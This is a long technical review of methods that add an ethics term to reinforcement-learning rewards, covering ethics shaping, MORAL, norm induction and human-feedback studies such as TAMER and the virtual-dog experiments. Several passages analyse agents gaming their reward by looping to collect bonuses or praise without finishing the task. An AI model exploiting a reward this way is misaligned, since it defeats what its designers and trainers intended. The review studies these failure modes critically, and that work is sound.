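- If people take the action with a probability above a high threshold, and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the ethics term is a bonus of c_p × D.
- In all other cases the ethics term is 0.

The penalty applies to actions such as jumping a queue or hurting someone, and the bonus to stopping to help a badly injured person, for example. The designer chooses c_n and c_p. If a state has four possible actions and nobody has been recorded in it, each action has a human probability of 0.25. That lies between the thresholds, so the agent gets no moral guidance in that state.

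At the hospital junction, suppose that three nurses have passed and all of them took the quiet corridor. The human probability of taking the patient's corridor is then 1 / 6,860, or about 0.00015, and

D = 0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.00015) + 0.12 × ln(0.12 / 0.99985) ≈ 7.4

With c_n at 1, the robot loses 7.4 points for pushing past the patient, well above the return gap of 2. But D would be only 2.3 after one nurse and about 259 after 100. It follows from Wu and Lin's formulas, though they do not discuss it, that the size of the penalty depends heavily on how many people walked by. The robot would lose far more points for the same act at a busy junction than at a quiet one, and would lose no more for a grave wrong than for a trivial one with the same counts.

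D also describes the state as a whole, so all penalised actions in a given state receive the same penalty. Suppose 100 people cross a square next to a sleeping baby, and 35 go right, 32 go up, 28 go left and 5 step on the baby. The formula makes going right almost certain and gives each of the other three moves a probability below 0.02 per cent. An untrained agent that considers all four moves equally good would lose about 28 × c_n points for stepping on the baby and the same number for going up. How often this happened in Wu and Lin's experiments depends on how many walks they generated and where they set the thresholds, neither of which they report.

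### A penalty that shrinks as the agent learns

A fixed penalty works once it exceeds the return gap, but Wu and Lin's penalty depends on the agent's Q-values, which change in response to the penalty. As the agent loses its preference for the wrong action, D falls, and so does the penalty.

This can undo the effect. At the junction with three nurses, with c_n at 0.4 and no bonus for the quiet corridor, the first penalty is 0.4 × 7.4 ≈ 3.0 points, which would be enough to close the gap of 2 if it stayed that size. But the penalty shrinks as the Q-value of the short route falls from 16, and both stop changing when the penalty is about 1.7. The short route is then worth 14.3 and the long one 14, so the robot keeps pushing past the patient. To change the robot's choice, the penalty must be at least 2 points when the two routes have equal Q-values. D is only 3.7 at that point, so c_n must be more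 than 0.54.

The usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy assume a fixed reward function. Wu and Lin offer no proof for a reward that changes with the agent's estimates.

Shrinkage may be useful for the bonus, because it could discourage the robot from collecting it repeatedly. In their milk experiment, the state is just the robot's position, so it doesn't record whether the robot has already comforted a crying baby. The robot could step away and come back to collect the bonus again, creating a reward cycle. But the bonus falls as the robot becomes more likely to make the move that earns it, and stops once the robot is as likely to make that move as people are. Whether the bonus falls fast enough to remove the incentive to loop depends on the constants.

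### Milk, cats and stranded pensioners

Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulated tasks. They used SARSA, a learning algorithm that updates the Q-value of each action using the reward and the Q-value of the agent's next action. In each task they compared SARSA with and without the ethics term, and they report the best-performing settings for each version. They present the results as curves, without a table of final scores.

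In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares, from one corner to the milk in the opposite corner. There are 16 babies on the floor, and 5 of them are crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step, and comforting or hurting a baby doesn't change it. There are 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, and they all earn the same task reward, so the ethics term often only has to break ties between them.

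On average over 1,000 runs, the agent stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones when its reward included the ethics term. Learning curves from 150 runs suggested that the extra demands did not slow the agent much in learning its task. The agent even comforted more babies than the people in the data did. Wu and Lin explain that rewards feed back into the Q-values of earlier moves, so the agent plans a whole route, while the people only reacted to what was next to them.

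However, Wu and Lin generated the human data with a computer program. The program walked at random while following two rules, each with a probability of 0.95: it avoided stepping on quiet babies, and it comforted a crying baby when beside one. A random walker doesn't plan its route, so an agent that does should easily outperform it.

Driving and Avoiding takes place on a road with several lanes. The agent drives faster than all the other cars and can steer left, steer right or go straight. Wounded cats lie in some of the lanes, representing injured people or confused elderly people. The agent loses 20 points for colliding with another car and gains 0.5 for going straight, but there is no penalty for hitting a cat. It observes which lane it is in and the rough distance to the nearest car and the nearest cat in its own lane and the adjacent lanes. Over 150 runs, the ethics term significantly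 reduced the number of cats hit, while collisions and total reward did not differ significantly.

The demonstrations again came from rules, this time with some randomness added. The rules put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions. If the demonstrator had to hit either a cat or an occupied car, it would hit the car, and the agent would learn from the ethics term that this is what people do. Many people would disagree if the animal really were a cat. The task reward discourages hitting the car because it deducts 20 points for a collision. Since collisions did not noticeably increase, either such conflicts were rare or the task reward usually outweighed the ethics term, and the curves don't show which.

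In Driving and Rescuing, elderly people with dementia replace the cats, and the agent rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. This is harder than avoiding a cat, which the agent can do in several ways, because it can reach a person in only one way. Over 150 runs, the agent with the ethics term rescued significantly more people, with little difference in collisions. It earned slightly less reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the lane changes that a rescue requires.

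In the first driving task, the right response to a figure on the road is to go around it, while in the second it is to drive straight at it. The algorithm handled both because it learned each response from demonstrations and has no concept of harm or help. This is the paper's best evidence for its central idea, that new data can replace new penalties.

The experiments can't show that the idea saves work, though. Wu and Lin wanted to spare designers from writing out moral rules, but they had to write such rules to produce their data. They also compared the method only with an agent that had no ethical guidance. Two other obvious comparisons would be with an agent given a hand-written penalty for each quiet baby and with inverse reinforcement learning, whose resource demands they criticise.

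It is also unclear whether the tally would work with real recordings. It needs several people to have been in the same state as the agent, and exactly the same situation rarely occurs twice on a real street. Someone has to decide which features define a state, as Wu and Lin did with lanes and distances. *MORAL* (2022) similarly objects that ethics shaping does not scale beyond hand-engineered features.

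Wu and Lin also claim that the ethics term makes exploration less dangerous, because the agent made far fewer unethical decisions during training. But the agent is penalised only after it acts, so the term mainly prevents it from repeating unethical acts. The milk robot has to step on a baby from a given square before it can learn not to do so from there.

Using the human policy to choose actions could also prevent some first offences. Griffith and colleagues designed their formula for choosing actions and argued against turning feedback into a reward. When the judge commented on every action and was always right, their method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for reward shaping, on a scale where an unaided agent scores 0. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) builds on their approach to steer agents that have already finished training.

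### Whether common behaviour is ethical

Wu and Lin's premise holds by construction for synthetic demonstrators who obey moral rules 95 per cent of the time. Whether it holds for real people was already disputed when Wu and Lin wrote. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) had warned in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that an agent that learns from unethical behaviour will behave unethically.

Their example is a shop that sells a trinket for 30 dollars. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, which can buy it or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30, and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught. If that chance is below 30 per cent, stealing is worth more, and an inverse reinforcement learner that observes reward-maximising agents will learn to steal.

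Wu and Lin reply that their demonstrators don't have to be good at the agent's task, or even attempt it. If the data come from people with many different goals, most of those people will follow the same universal code, and the code will show up in the tally.

This reply is a good one when only a minority do wrong. If 40 customers out of 100 steal and 60 pay, the human policy is practically certain to pay, and the agent is penalised for stealing. But the formula favours whatever the majority does, right or wrong. If 60 drivers out of 100 break the speed limit on some road, the formula treats keeping to the limit as something people almost never do, and a driving agent loses points for it. If most passers-by in the recordings hurry past an injured man, the agent can earn a bonus for hurrying past too, which is one of the faults Wu and Lin set out to fix.

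Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) raise this objection against Wu and Lin in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*. They point out that people drive too fast and put others at risk, and sometimes act out of spite or jealousy. Somebody, perhaps a regulator or an ethicist, would have to judge whether the data shows ethical conduct. That is tedious with a large dataset, and it brings back some of the labour that the method was supposed to remove.

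The premise also fails in the other direction, because plenty of rare behaviour is harmless or admirable. Few people carry a stranger's shopping home, for example. The agent's job may also be rare in the data, because the data come from people doing something else. Visitors to a hospital almost never enter the linen store, so a robot that has to deliver there could receive a penalty each time it goes in. Diverse data are easy to collect, but they contain little evidence about which unusual actions the task makes acceptable.

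Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for behaviour in familiar places such as an office or a park. They note that earlier research found that people within one society generally agree about such norms. This supports Wu and Lin's reliance on a common code, at least for a robot that stays in the society its data came from.

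Eriksson and colleagues found that norms differ systematically across societies. Societies that prioritise care and liberty over values such as purity are more permissive in general, particularly about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour seen as having bad consequences in a given situation. Norms have also changed over 20 years, becoming more permissive overall but less permissive towards the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A dataset from one city in one decade would therefore contain many norms specific to that place and time, and the formula would give these the same near-certainty as a rule against hurting babies.

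People do take frequency as a clue to what is acceptable, but the number of different people who do something seems to matter more than the raw frequency. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* draws this conclusion from a study in which participants read about behaviour in an imaginary city and judged how acceptable it was for the people who lived there. They rated it as more acceptable if many different people did it. They also rated good behaviour above neutral behaviour and neutral above bad, so frequency did not replace their own sense of right and wrong.

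Wu and Lin's tally counts every occurrence of an action, so a courier who pushes past the patient 30 times outweighs ten visitors who each take the quiet corridor once. Counting each person only once per state would be an easy improvement, provided the recordings identify individuals.

### Norms that depend on what happened before

Arnold and colleagues' other objection concerns norms that depend on what happened earlier. They construct an environment of three states, in which the right action in one state depends on which state came before. With any reward that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. In their example, every policy of this kind breaks the norm half the time, so no such reward can teach the norm.

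In a hospital version, a robot coming from the isolation ward might have to turn towards a washing station and disinfect its wheels, while one coming from the kitchen should drive straight on. Both pass through the same square. If the state is only the robot's position, it leaves out where the robot came from, which determines the right action.

Wu and Lin answer that their method can keep a queue of recent observations for each state. New observations push out old ones, so when a norm disappears, the penalties that came from it disappear too. This would work well if the hospital abolished the washing rule in April. It also partly answers another criticism from Chaput and colleagues, that a change in social norms would probably require a new dataset and retraining the agent from scratch. However, somebody would have to keep recording people, and the agent would have to keep learning.

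But the queue tracks changes in what people generally do, whereas the washing rule depends on where this particular robot was a minute ago. Suppose that staff arrive at the square alternately from the ward and the kitchen, and all of them obey the rule. A queue of the last six observations always holds three turns and three straight runs, so the human policy is split evenly and gives no guidance. A queue of five holds three of one and two of the other, so the human policy is 95 per cent in favour of whichever is in the majority, and the majority switches each time someone goes by. Neither queue records where the robot has come from. Wu and Lin report no experiment with a queue.

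The natural remedy is to add the missing fact to the state. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting" and point out that something outside the learning method has to determine what to add. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, argue that a designer who knows which parts of the past matter to a norm virtually knows the norm already. Recording the entire past avoids that choice, but then the agent never enters the same state twice, so a method based on counting would have no repeated visits to count.

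Kasenberg and colleagues also ran an experiment with a robot that cares for a patient. At each time step, the patient has a 0.1 probability of signalling consent to care and a 0.1 probability of withdrawing it, and the robot must act on the most recent signal. The state records a signal only at the moment it arrives. After watching correct demonstrations, an inverse reinforcement learner did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps in each of 500 trials.

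This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the state also records whether the robot gave care in the previous step. The robot can therefore obey each new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. After the first signal, this rule is always right, although a single slip would persist until the next signal. Demonstrators who follow the norm also always do the same thing in the same state after the first signal, so Wu and Lin's tally would pick up the rule. Their method has difficulty when the state records nothing about the relevant past, as in Grab a Milk, where the state contains only the robot's position.

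Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, learn from ordinary behaviour without relying on raw frequency or the present state. They define a norm as a rule that classifies whole histories as compliant or non-compliant. In their simulated world, for example, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 per cent polluted.

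Their agents infer norms from behaviour that seems to go against self-interest. By that standard, a nurse who is in a hurry and still takes the long corridor is strong evidence of a norm, while a nurse who is on her way to the coffee machine is not. The learner then works with

task reward − sum over possible norms of (probability that the norm holds × cost of breaking it, if the agent has broken it)

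This is also an ethics term, but it separates the probability of a norm from the penalty for breaking it, which Wu and Lin's divergence combines. Further observations can raise the probability to 1 at most, and they don't change the penalty. A hundred nurses would make the robot more certain of the norm than three did, but they wouldn't make the penalty for a violation a hundred times as large.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. But the designer has to supply a space of possible rules, and the learner needs a reasonably accurate model of what other people want. The method still assumes that most people comply with the norms they share. Spite could mislead it if it were common enough, because spiteful people often act against their own interests, which the learner might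 mistake for following a norm.

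## Several demonstrators with different norms: the MORAL method

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner looks for norms that most people share, and Wu and Lin pool everyone's behaviour into a single human policy. Both approaches work less well when people follow different norms. If nurses steer clear of patients and cleaners of wet floors, pooled records favour the norm of whichever group made more trips. *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), by Markus Peschl and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, instead learns a separate reward from each demonstrator, then uses a judge's answers to work out how much each reward should count.

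### One reward for each demonstrator

MORAL learns each reward by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two programs against each other. One is an agent that learns to behave like the nurse. The other is a classifier that receives moves from both and estimates the probability that a given move came from the nurse. For action a in state s, the estimate is

D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a | s))

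Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and f is a score computed by a neural network. Training adjusts f so that the classifier can better tell the nurse's moves from the agent's. The agent earns ln D − ln(1 − D) for each move, which simplifies to f − ln π, so it earns the most by making moves that the classifier attributes to the nurse. Training alternates between the classifier and the agent.

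Once the agent copies the nurse so well that the classifier does no better than chance, D is 1/2 for every move. The formula then makes e^f equal to π, which now matches the nurse's probability of taking the action. Suppose the task has a single decision and the nurse takes the quiet corridor nine times out of ten. Then f settles at ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for the quiet corridor and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for the patient's corridor. MORAL keeps f as the nurse's reward.

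The gap of 2.2 depends on the proportions, not the number of trips, so 10 nurses and 1,000 nurses who split the same way produce the same reward. Wu and Lin's penalty would be far larger for the 1,000 nurses. Unlike a tally, the network can also score situations that no nurse encountered, but those scores are extrapolations and may be wrong.

After repeating this for the cleaner and any other demonstrators, the program trains the agent on

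w₀ × task reward + w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

with one weight for the task and one for each demonstrator. Dividing everything by w₀ doesn't change which policy is best, and it leaves the task reward plus an ethics term.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the quiet corridor, so the delivery robot must either push past the patient or leave tracks on the wet floor. The nurse's learned reward comes to −6 for the short route and 0 for the long one, and the cleaner's comes to 0 and −4. The task returns are still 16 and 14. If the task has a weight of 0.5 and the two norms share the other 0.5, the totals might be:

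| Weight on nurse's reward | Weight on cleaner's reward | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

With the first set of weights the robot pushes past the patient, and with the second it crosses the wet floor. Its choice changes when the weight on the nurse's reward passes 0.3.

No route satisfies both norms, so the weight that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate to guarantee ethical behaviour does not help here. In MORAL, a judge instead compares two runs and picks the better one. The method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after each choice, using the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how probable that choice was under each set of weights.

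Imagine that the two rows of the table are the only candidates, and that they start out equally probable. The average weight on the nurse's reward is then 0.25, so the robot takes the short route. A judge compares the two routes and prefers the long one. That answer had a probability of 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 under the first set of weights and 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the second set now has a probability of

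0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) ≈ 0.86

The average weight on the nurse's reward rises to 0.36, and the robot switches to the long route after a single answer. MORAL does the same with a continuous range of weights.

The method is called "active" because the program chooses which pairs of runs to show the judge. It looks for pairs where plausible sets of weights predict different answers, since an answer they all predict would provide little information. It also adjusts one agent as the answers come in, so it doesn't need to train a separate policy for every set of weights the judge might favour.

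### Twenty-five simulated answers

Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent delivering packages can also help people, clean the street and steer around vases. In the second, an emergency, it has to deal with a fire and rescue people. The agent can't do everything in the time available, so what it does depends on the weights. The method used 25 comparisons, and a program answered all of them. Peschl and colleagues report that they could tune the agent towards a variety of preferences.

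They compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which learns the whole reward from comparisons alone. MORAL should need fewer comparisons because it uses them to learn only a handful of weights, not all the parameters of a neural network. It may not reduce total human effort, though, because people must first provide the demonstrations.

A simulated judge can also be more consistent than a person. Peschl and colleagues therefore included tests with noisy and even adversarial answers, as well as demonstrators whose norms conflict. In the hospital example, if the judge's second answer mistakenly favours the short route, the probability of the second set of weights falls from 0.86 to 0.65. The average weight on the nurse's reward drops to just under 0.3, and the robot goes back to pushing past the patient. If the judge had given two correct answers instead of one,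 the mistake would not have changed the robot's behaviour.

Noise slows the learning and also affects which set the program settles on. With only these two candidates, a judge who tossed a coin would gradually lead the program to the second set, which fits random answers better because it treats the routes as more nearly equal. A judge who deliberately gave the opposite answer each time would lead it to the first set.

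### Who settles the conflict

Separate rewards protect a minority to some extent. A cleaner outnumbered by nurses still has their own reward, whereas Wu and Lin's formula would have almost eliminated the cleaner's norm. But MORAL learns the weights from a single judge, so if that judge is a nurse, the cleaner's weight may end up close to zero. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out more generally in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that methods with several rewards can find the efficient trade-offs but don't determine which one to deploy.

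In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn different weights for different groups of people. Each person compares pairs of runs, judging which better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which they prefer overall. The method uses the judgments about particular values to learn one reward per value for the whole society, assuming that people nearly agree about what each value means. It uses the overall preferences to group people who attach similar importance to the values, and learns a separate policy for each group.

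Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also used simulated people. Fifteen judged a firefighting task, in which professional practice competed with saving lives at all costs, and 28 judged a driving task that involved arriving, keeping pedestrians safe and avoiding bumps. On comparisons not used in training, the group weights matched about 97 per cent of individual preferences in the firefighting task and 91 per cent in the driving task. An earlier method that did not learn groups matched 92 and 89 per cent, using groups that the researchers added afterwards.

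Good predictions did not always lead to the best behaviour. In the firefighting task, only 47 per cent of the group weights produced a policy exactly on the true set of best trade-offs, though the others were generally close. Separate policies also work best when each group can have its own robot, since a hospital with only one robot still has to decide whose policy to use.

### Compromises that a weighted sum passes over

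Both methods add the norms together, so they miss some compromises no matter who answers the questions. A single weight on an ethics term has the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot can also go through the basement in 6 steps, passing a patient at a greater distance and crossing a smaller wet patch. On this route, the task return is 14, the nurse's reward is −3 and the cleaner's is −2. The nurse and the cleaner are each only half as unhappy with it as with the route they like least.

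No set of positive weights selects the basement. The short and long routes average 15 for the task, −3 for the nurse and −2 for the cleaner, which is as good as the basement for both norms and better for the task. Whatever the weights, at least one of the two routes has a weighted total as high as their average or higher, so it beats the basement. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner with the same problem, who wants to partly satisfy different clients by digging at a poorer site that has both of the minerals they want.

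How much this matters depends on the task. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a simulated submarine that finds more valuable treasure the farther it travels. The task had ten trade-offs between treasure and time in which neither could improve without making the other worse. Trying eleven settings of the weights found only the two at the extremes, while an algorithm that learns a whole set of trade-offs at once found nine.

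An agent that may act at random has more options. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that the average returns of random policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Each of the best trade-offs is therefore optimal under some set of weights, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the hospital, a robot that tosses a coin between the short and long routes gives the nurse and the cleaner the same averages as the basement, and delivers faster. However, the coin toss is optimal only at weights where the two routes tie, and either route alone scores just as well there, so the robot has no reason to learn the coin toss.

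The hospital may also care about what happens on each trip rather than on average. With the coin toss, the robot pushes past the patient on half of its trips, and in the basement it never does. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, which counts MORAL among the methods that use linear weights, tests a limit on violations within each episode. No linear weighting can express such a limit. The agents played Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. One training method rewarded the game score only while the episode stayed within the limit.

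With a limit of one violation, that method averaged 1.04 violations in the worst tenth of episodes, while agents trained with fixed weights averaged 2.20 at a matching average score. Average violations were also the same, so comparing only averages would have missed this difference.

### The criticism that one number hides moral trade-offs

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that combining different moral considerations into a single reward hides trade-offs and encourages the agent to exploit the reward as a proxy. Moral rewards usually have no common scale, so the result of adding them depends on the units. Keeping the rewards separate leaves open which of the best trade-offs to deploy.

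Learned weights partly answer this. Anyone can see that the nurse's reward has a weight of 0.4 and the cleaner's 0.1, and can dispute those numbers. The scale of each reward also matters less. If the nurse's reward for the short route were −12 instead of −6, halving its weight would leave every total unchanged, and enough answers from the judge should lead to the smaller weight. But when the rewards represent rival ethical theories, the judge's answers will produce an exchange rate between them even if the theories don't allow one. Ecoffet and Lehman would rather have each theory's influence depend on its credibility, not on the scale of its rewards.

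The proxy problem remains. The network that learned from the nurse might mistakenly give a high score for parking outside a ward. The weights can reduce the effect of that mistake only by also reducing the effect of everything else the network learned from the nurse. Each demonstrator's reward is also a single number, so if the nurse cares about both patients' sleep and their privacy, the weights can't adjust them separately.

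Ghasemi and Crowley want ethical behaviour to be a disposition that persists when incentives change. Fixed weights are no better than a fixed penalty at ensuring this. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1, if the long route were 3 steps longer, the robot would go back to using the patient's corridor.

One approach they recommend penalises the agent for departing from a policy that represents a virtue, such as honesty:

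expected return − λ × distance from the virtuous policy

This is also a single number, and somebody has to choose λ, which they admit can be difficult in complex tasks. They also favour keeping moral values as separate rewards, as MORAL does until it trains the agent. But they ask whether any of these methods can avoid eventually turning ethics back into one reward. If none can, they suggest, the problem may be standard reinforcement learning and not just the design of particular algorithms.

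## Approval and disapproval given during training

The judge in MORAL compares finished runs, but a nurse on a hospital ward is more likely to say "good" or "stop that" while the robot is still moving. The simplest way to turn these remarks into an ethics term is to score them as +1 and −1 and add them to the task reward. The robot will then try to maximise its total score. This works if the nurse meant the remarks as rewards to be maximised, but if they were comments on what the robot had just done, adding them up can produce unintended behaviour.

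### Payments or comments

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) sets out two hypotheses about what people expect of a learner when they reward or punish it. In the paper's example, an owner wants a dog, Fido, to enter the house by the path and keep out of the flowerbeds. If the owner uses feedback as reinforcement, a biscuit is an incentive, and Fido should look for whatever behaviour earns the most biscuits. If the owner uses feedback as communication, a biscuit means "that was right", and Fido should work out the right action in each place.

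Let F(s, a) be the feedback for action a in state s. A learner that maximises reward chooses its actions to make this total as large as possible:

F(s₀, a₀) + γF(s₁, a₁) + γ²F(s₂, a₂) + …

A learner that treats feedback as communication chooses the action with the highest F(s₀, a₀). It ignores the later terms because they are feedback on later actions.

Both learners behave the same way when there is only one choice to make, such as which lever to press. They can behave differently when they can return to where they started, because feedback that correctly labels every step may also create a cycle that earns reward each time it is repeated. A teacher who thinks of feedback as reward should avoid such cycles, so Ho and colleagues looked for them in the feedback people gave.

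### Training virtual dogs

The dogs walked on a three-by-three grid. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner, and the other four squares were garden. Thirty-nine people watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog. After each move they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing (0) and praise to a few treats (+1).

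Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback for one loop, which followed the path for three steps and returned to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. About nine in ten participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

Of the 39 participants, 17 praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 17 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. Most of these 17 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their feedback. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog.

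People who praised every step on the path were rating whether each step was permissible, which is also what an ethics term is meant to measure. The problem came from rewarding permissible steps instead of only punishing impermissible ones.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback, and on the last day it walked the loop. The feedback for the loop averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 people. People praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but they didn't stop praising them.

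Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) added several tests in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. One checked whether mixing words and physical feedback on the slider had confused people. Reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 35 of the 40 participants who used only words, and 36 of the 40 who used only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits. In another test, the researchers gave 41 people a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. By the end, feedback for the loop averaged +0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero, though people were still rewarding correct steps.

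### When the dog learns from the feedback

People might need to see a dog exploit their praise before they change how they give it. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three further experiments, with 180 participants each, using programs that actually learned. Four kinds of program maximised total feedback, and two inferred which behaviour the teacher wanted. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each.

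By the end, participants had taught both types of learner to stay on the path. But the reward-maximising dogs often walked up and down it collecting praise and never entered the house. People consistently taught the whole task only to the learners that treated feedback as communication. The result was similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy who had to keep his muddy shoes off a white carpet.

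The reward-maximising programs could learn the task. A simulated teacher trained all of them successfully by punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path and saving its large reward for the house. People didn't adopt this strategy. They didn't reduce their praise any faster for dogs that were exploiting that praise, and in one experiment they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead. People were generally less successful at training programs that were better at maximising reward. Ten short days may have been too little time for people to work out what was wrong, but a more capable learning algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

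An ethics term could fail in the same way. The dogs learned the rule about the garden, but many then stopped doing the job. However, they had no task reward and no penalty for walking. If each step carried a penalty of 1 point, as it does for the delivery robot, the six-step loop worth 1.20 units of feedback would produce a net gain only if a unit were worth more than 5 points. Going back and forth between two path squares, with praise of 0.5 for each step, would produce one if a unit were worth more than 2 points. A designer can therefore prevent looping by giving the feedback a low weight. But a larger return gap requires a higher weight to overcome it, which makes looping more likely to produce a net gain.

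### Predicting approval instead of collecting it

Six years before the first dog experiments, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had introduced a method called TAMER that avoids adding up feedback. The agent learns to predict what the trainer's feedback will be, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest case, with one stored prediction Ĥ(s, a) for each action in each state, feedback h changes it as follows:

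Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves towards the new feedback. The formula has no term for what happens next. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need one, because an attentive trainer considers the long-term effects of an action before judging it.

This removes the incentive to go round a loop for later praise. If the trainer praises a step towards the house and punishes a step back, the agent goes forward. But if the trainer praises every step on the path equally, as 17 of the 39 participants did, the predictions don't favour either direction.

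In practice the agent has to generalise to situations it hasn't met, so Knox and Stone calculated predictions from a weighted sum of features instead of storing them. They also had to allow for people's reaction times, because in Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. They divided each piece of feedback among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it.

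Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines in the third game. One earlier learning method had cleared about 5 lines by that stage and reached 50 only after 120 games. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER also learned quickly, but a well-tuned ordinary learner caught up after about five attempts.

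### Combining approval with a task reward

TAMER ignores the task reward, so the trainer has to teach the whole job. Ethics shaping needs both signals. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine them in Mountain Car, using predictions of approval that they had learned from two trainers, one typical and one the best of the 19. The method closest to an ethics term changes the reward to

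task reward + weight × Ĥ(s, a)

Another method leaves the reward alone and chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + weight × Ĥ(s, a)

Both improved on ordinary learning over 500 episodes. Adding the prediction only when choosing an action did best overall. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011) also found that influencing the choice of action worked better than altering what the agent learns from. It then tested letting the trainer give feedback while the agent was learning from the task reward, a setting that Knox and Stone (2012) also studied in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*.

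These results don't show which method is better for ethics, because Knox and Stone measured only the task reward. They describe the task reward as "flawless by definition" and human feedback as informative but flawed. They therefore multiplied the weight by 0.98 after every episode in both methods, so that human influence would fade and leave the optimal policies unchanged. Ethics shaping assumes instead that the task reward is missing something. If human influence faded, the robot would eventually go back to pushing past the patient, as it would with Behboudian and colleagues' fading advice.

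Even with a constant weight, the two methods can produce different moral behaviour. Suppose that a nurse objects only when the robot reaches the patient, one square into the short corridor. If the robot uses predicted disapproval only when choosing an action, the Q-values at the junction are still 16 for the short corridor and 14 for the quiet one, so it enters the short corridor and encounters the objection only when it is already facing the patient. If the disapproval is part of the reward, learning also lowers the short corridor's Q-value at the junction, and a penalty above 2 makes the robot take the quiet corridor from the start. The drawback of adding feedback to the reward is that praise can create cycles again.

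Of the eight methods, the one that used the predictions to build a potential had the least influence on the agent. Knox and Stone suggest that people's feedback mostly concerns which action is better in a given state and carries little information about which states are good, although their trainers may have adapted to TAMER.

### Praise for an improvement

TAMER predicts one level of approval for each action in each state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's feedback also depends on what the learner usually does. Participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two runs, some saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and others saw a good dog that took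 the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback for the first step of that run averaged +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. So people tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise.

This causes two problems for an ethics term. First, praise for a partial improvement rewards behaviour that is still wrong. Second, people punished the detour for being slow, as the instructions encouraged them to, even though it broke no rule about the green squares. Hospital staff who did the same would penalise a considerate route for a delay that the task reward already penalises.

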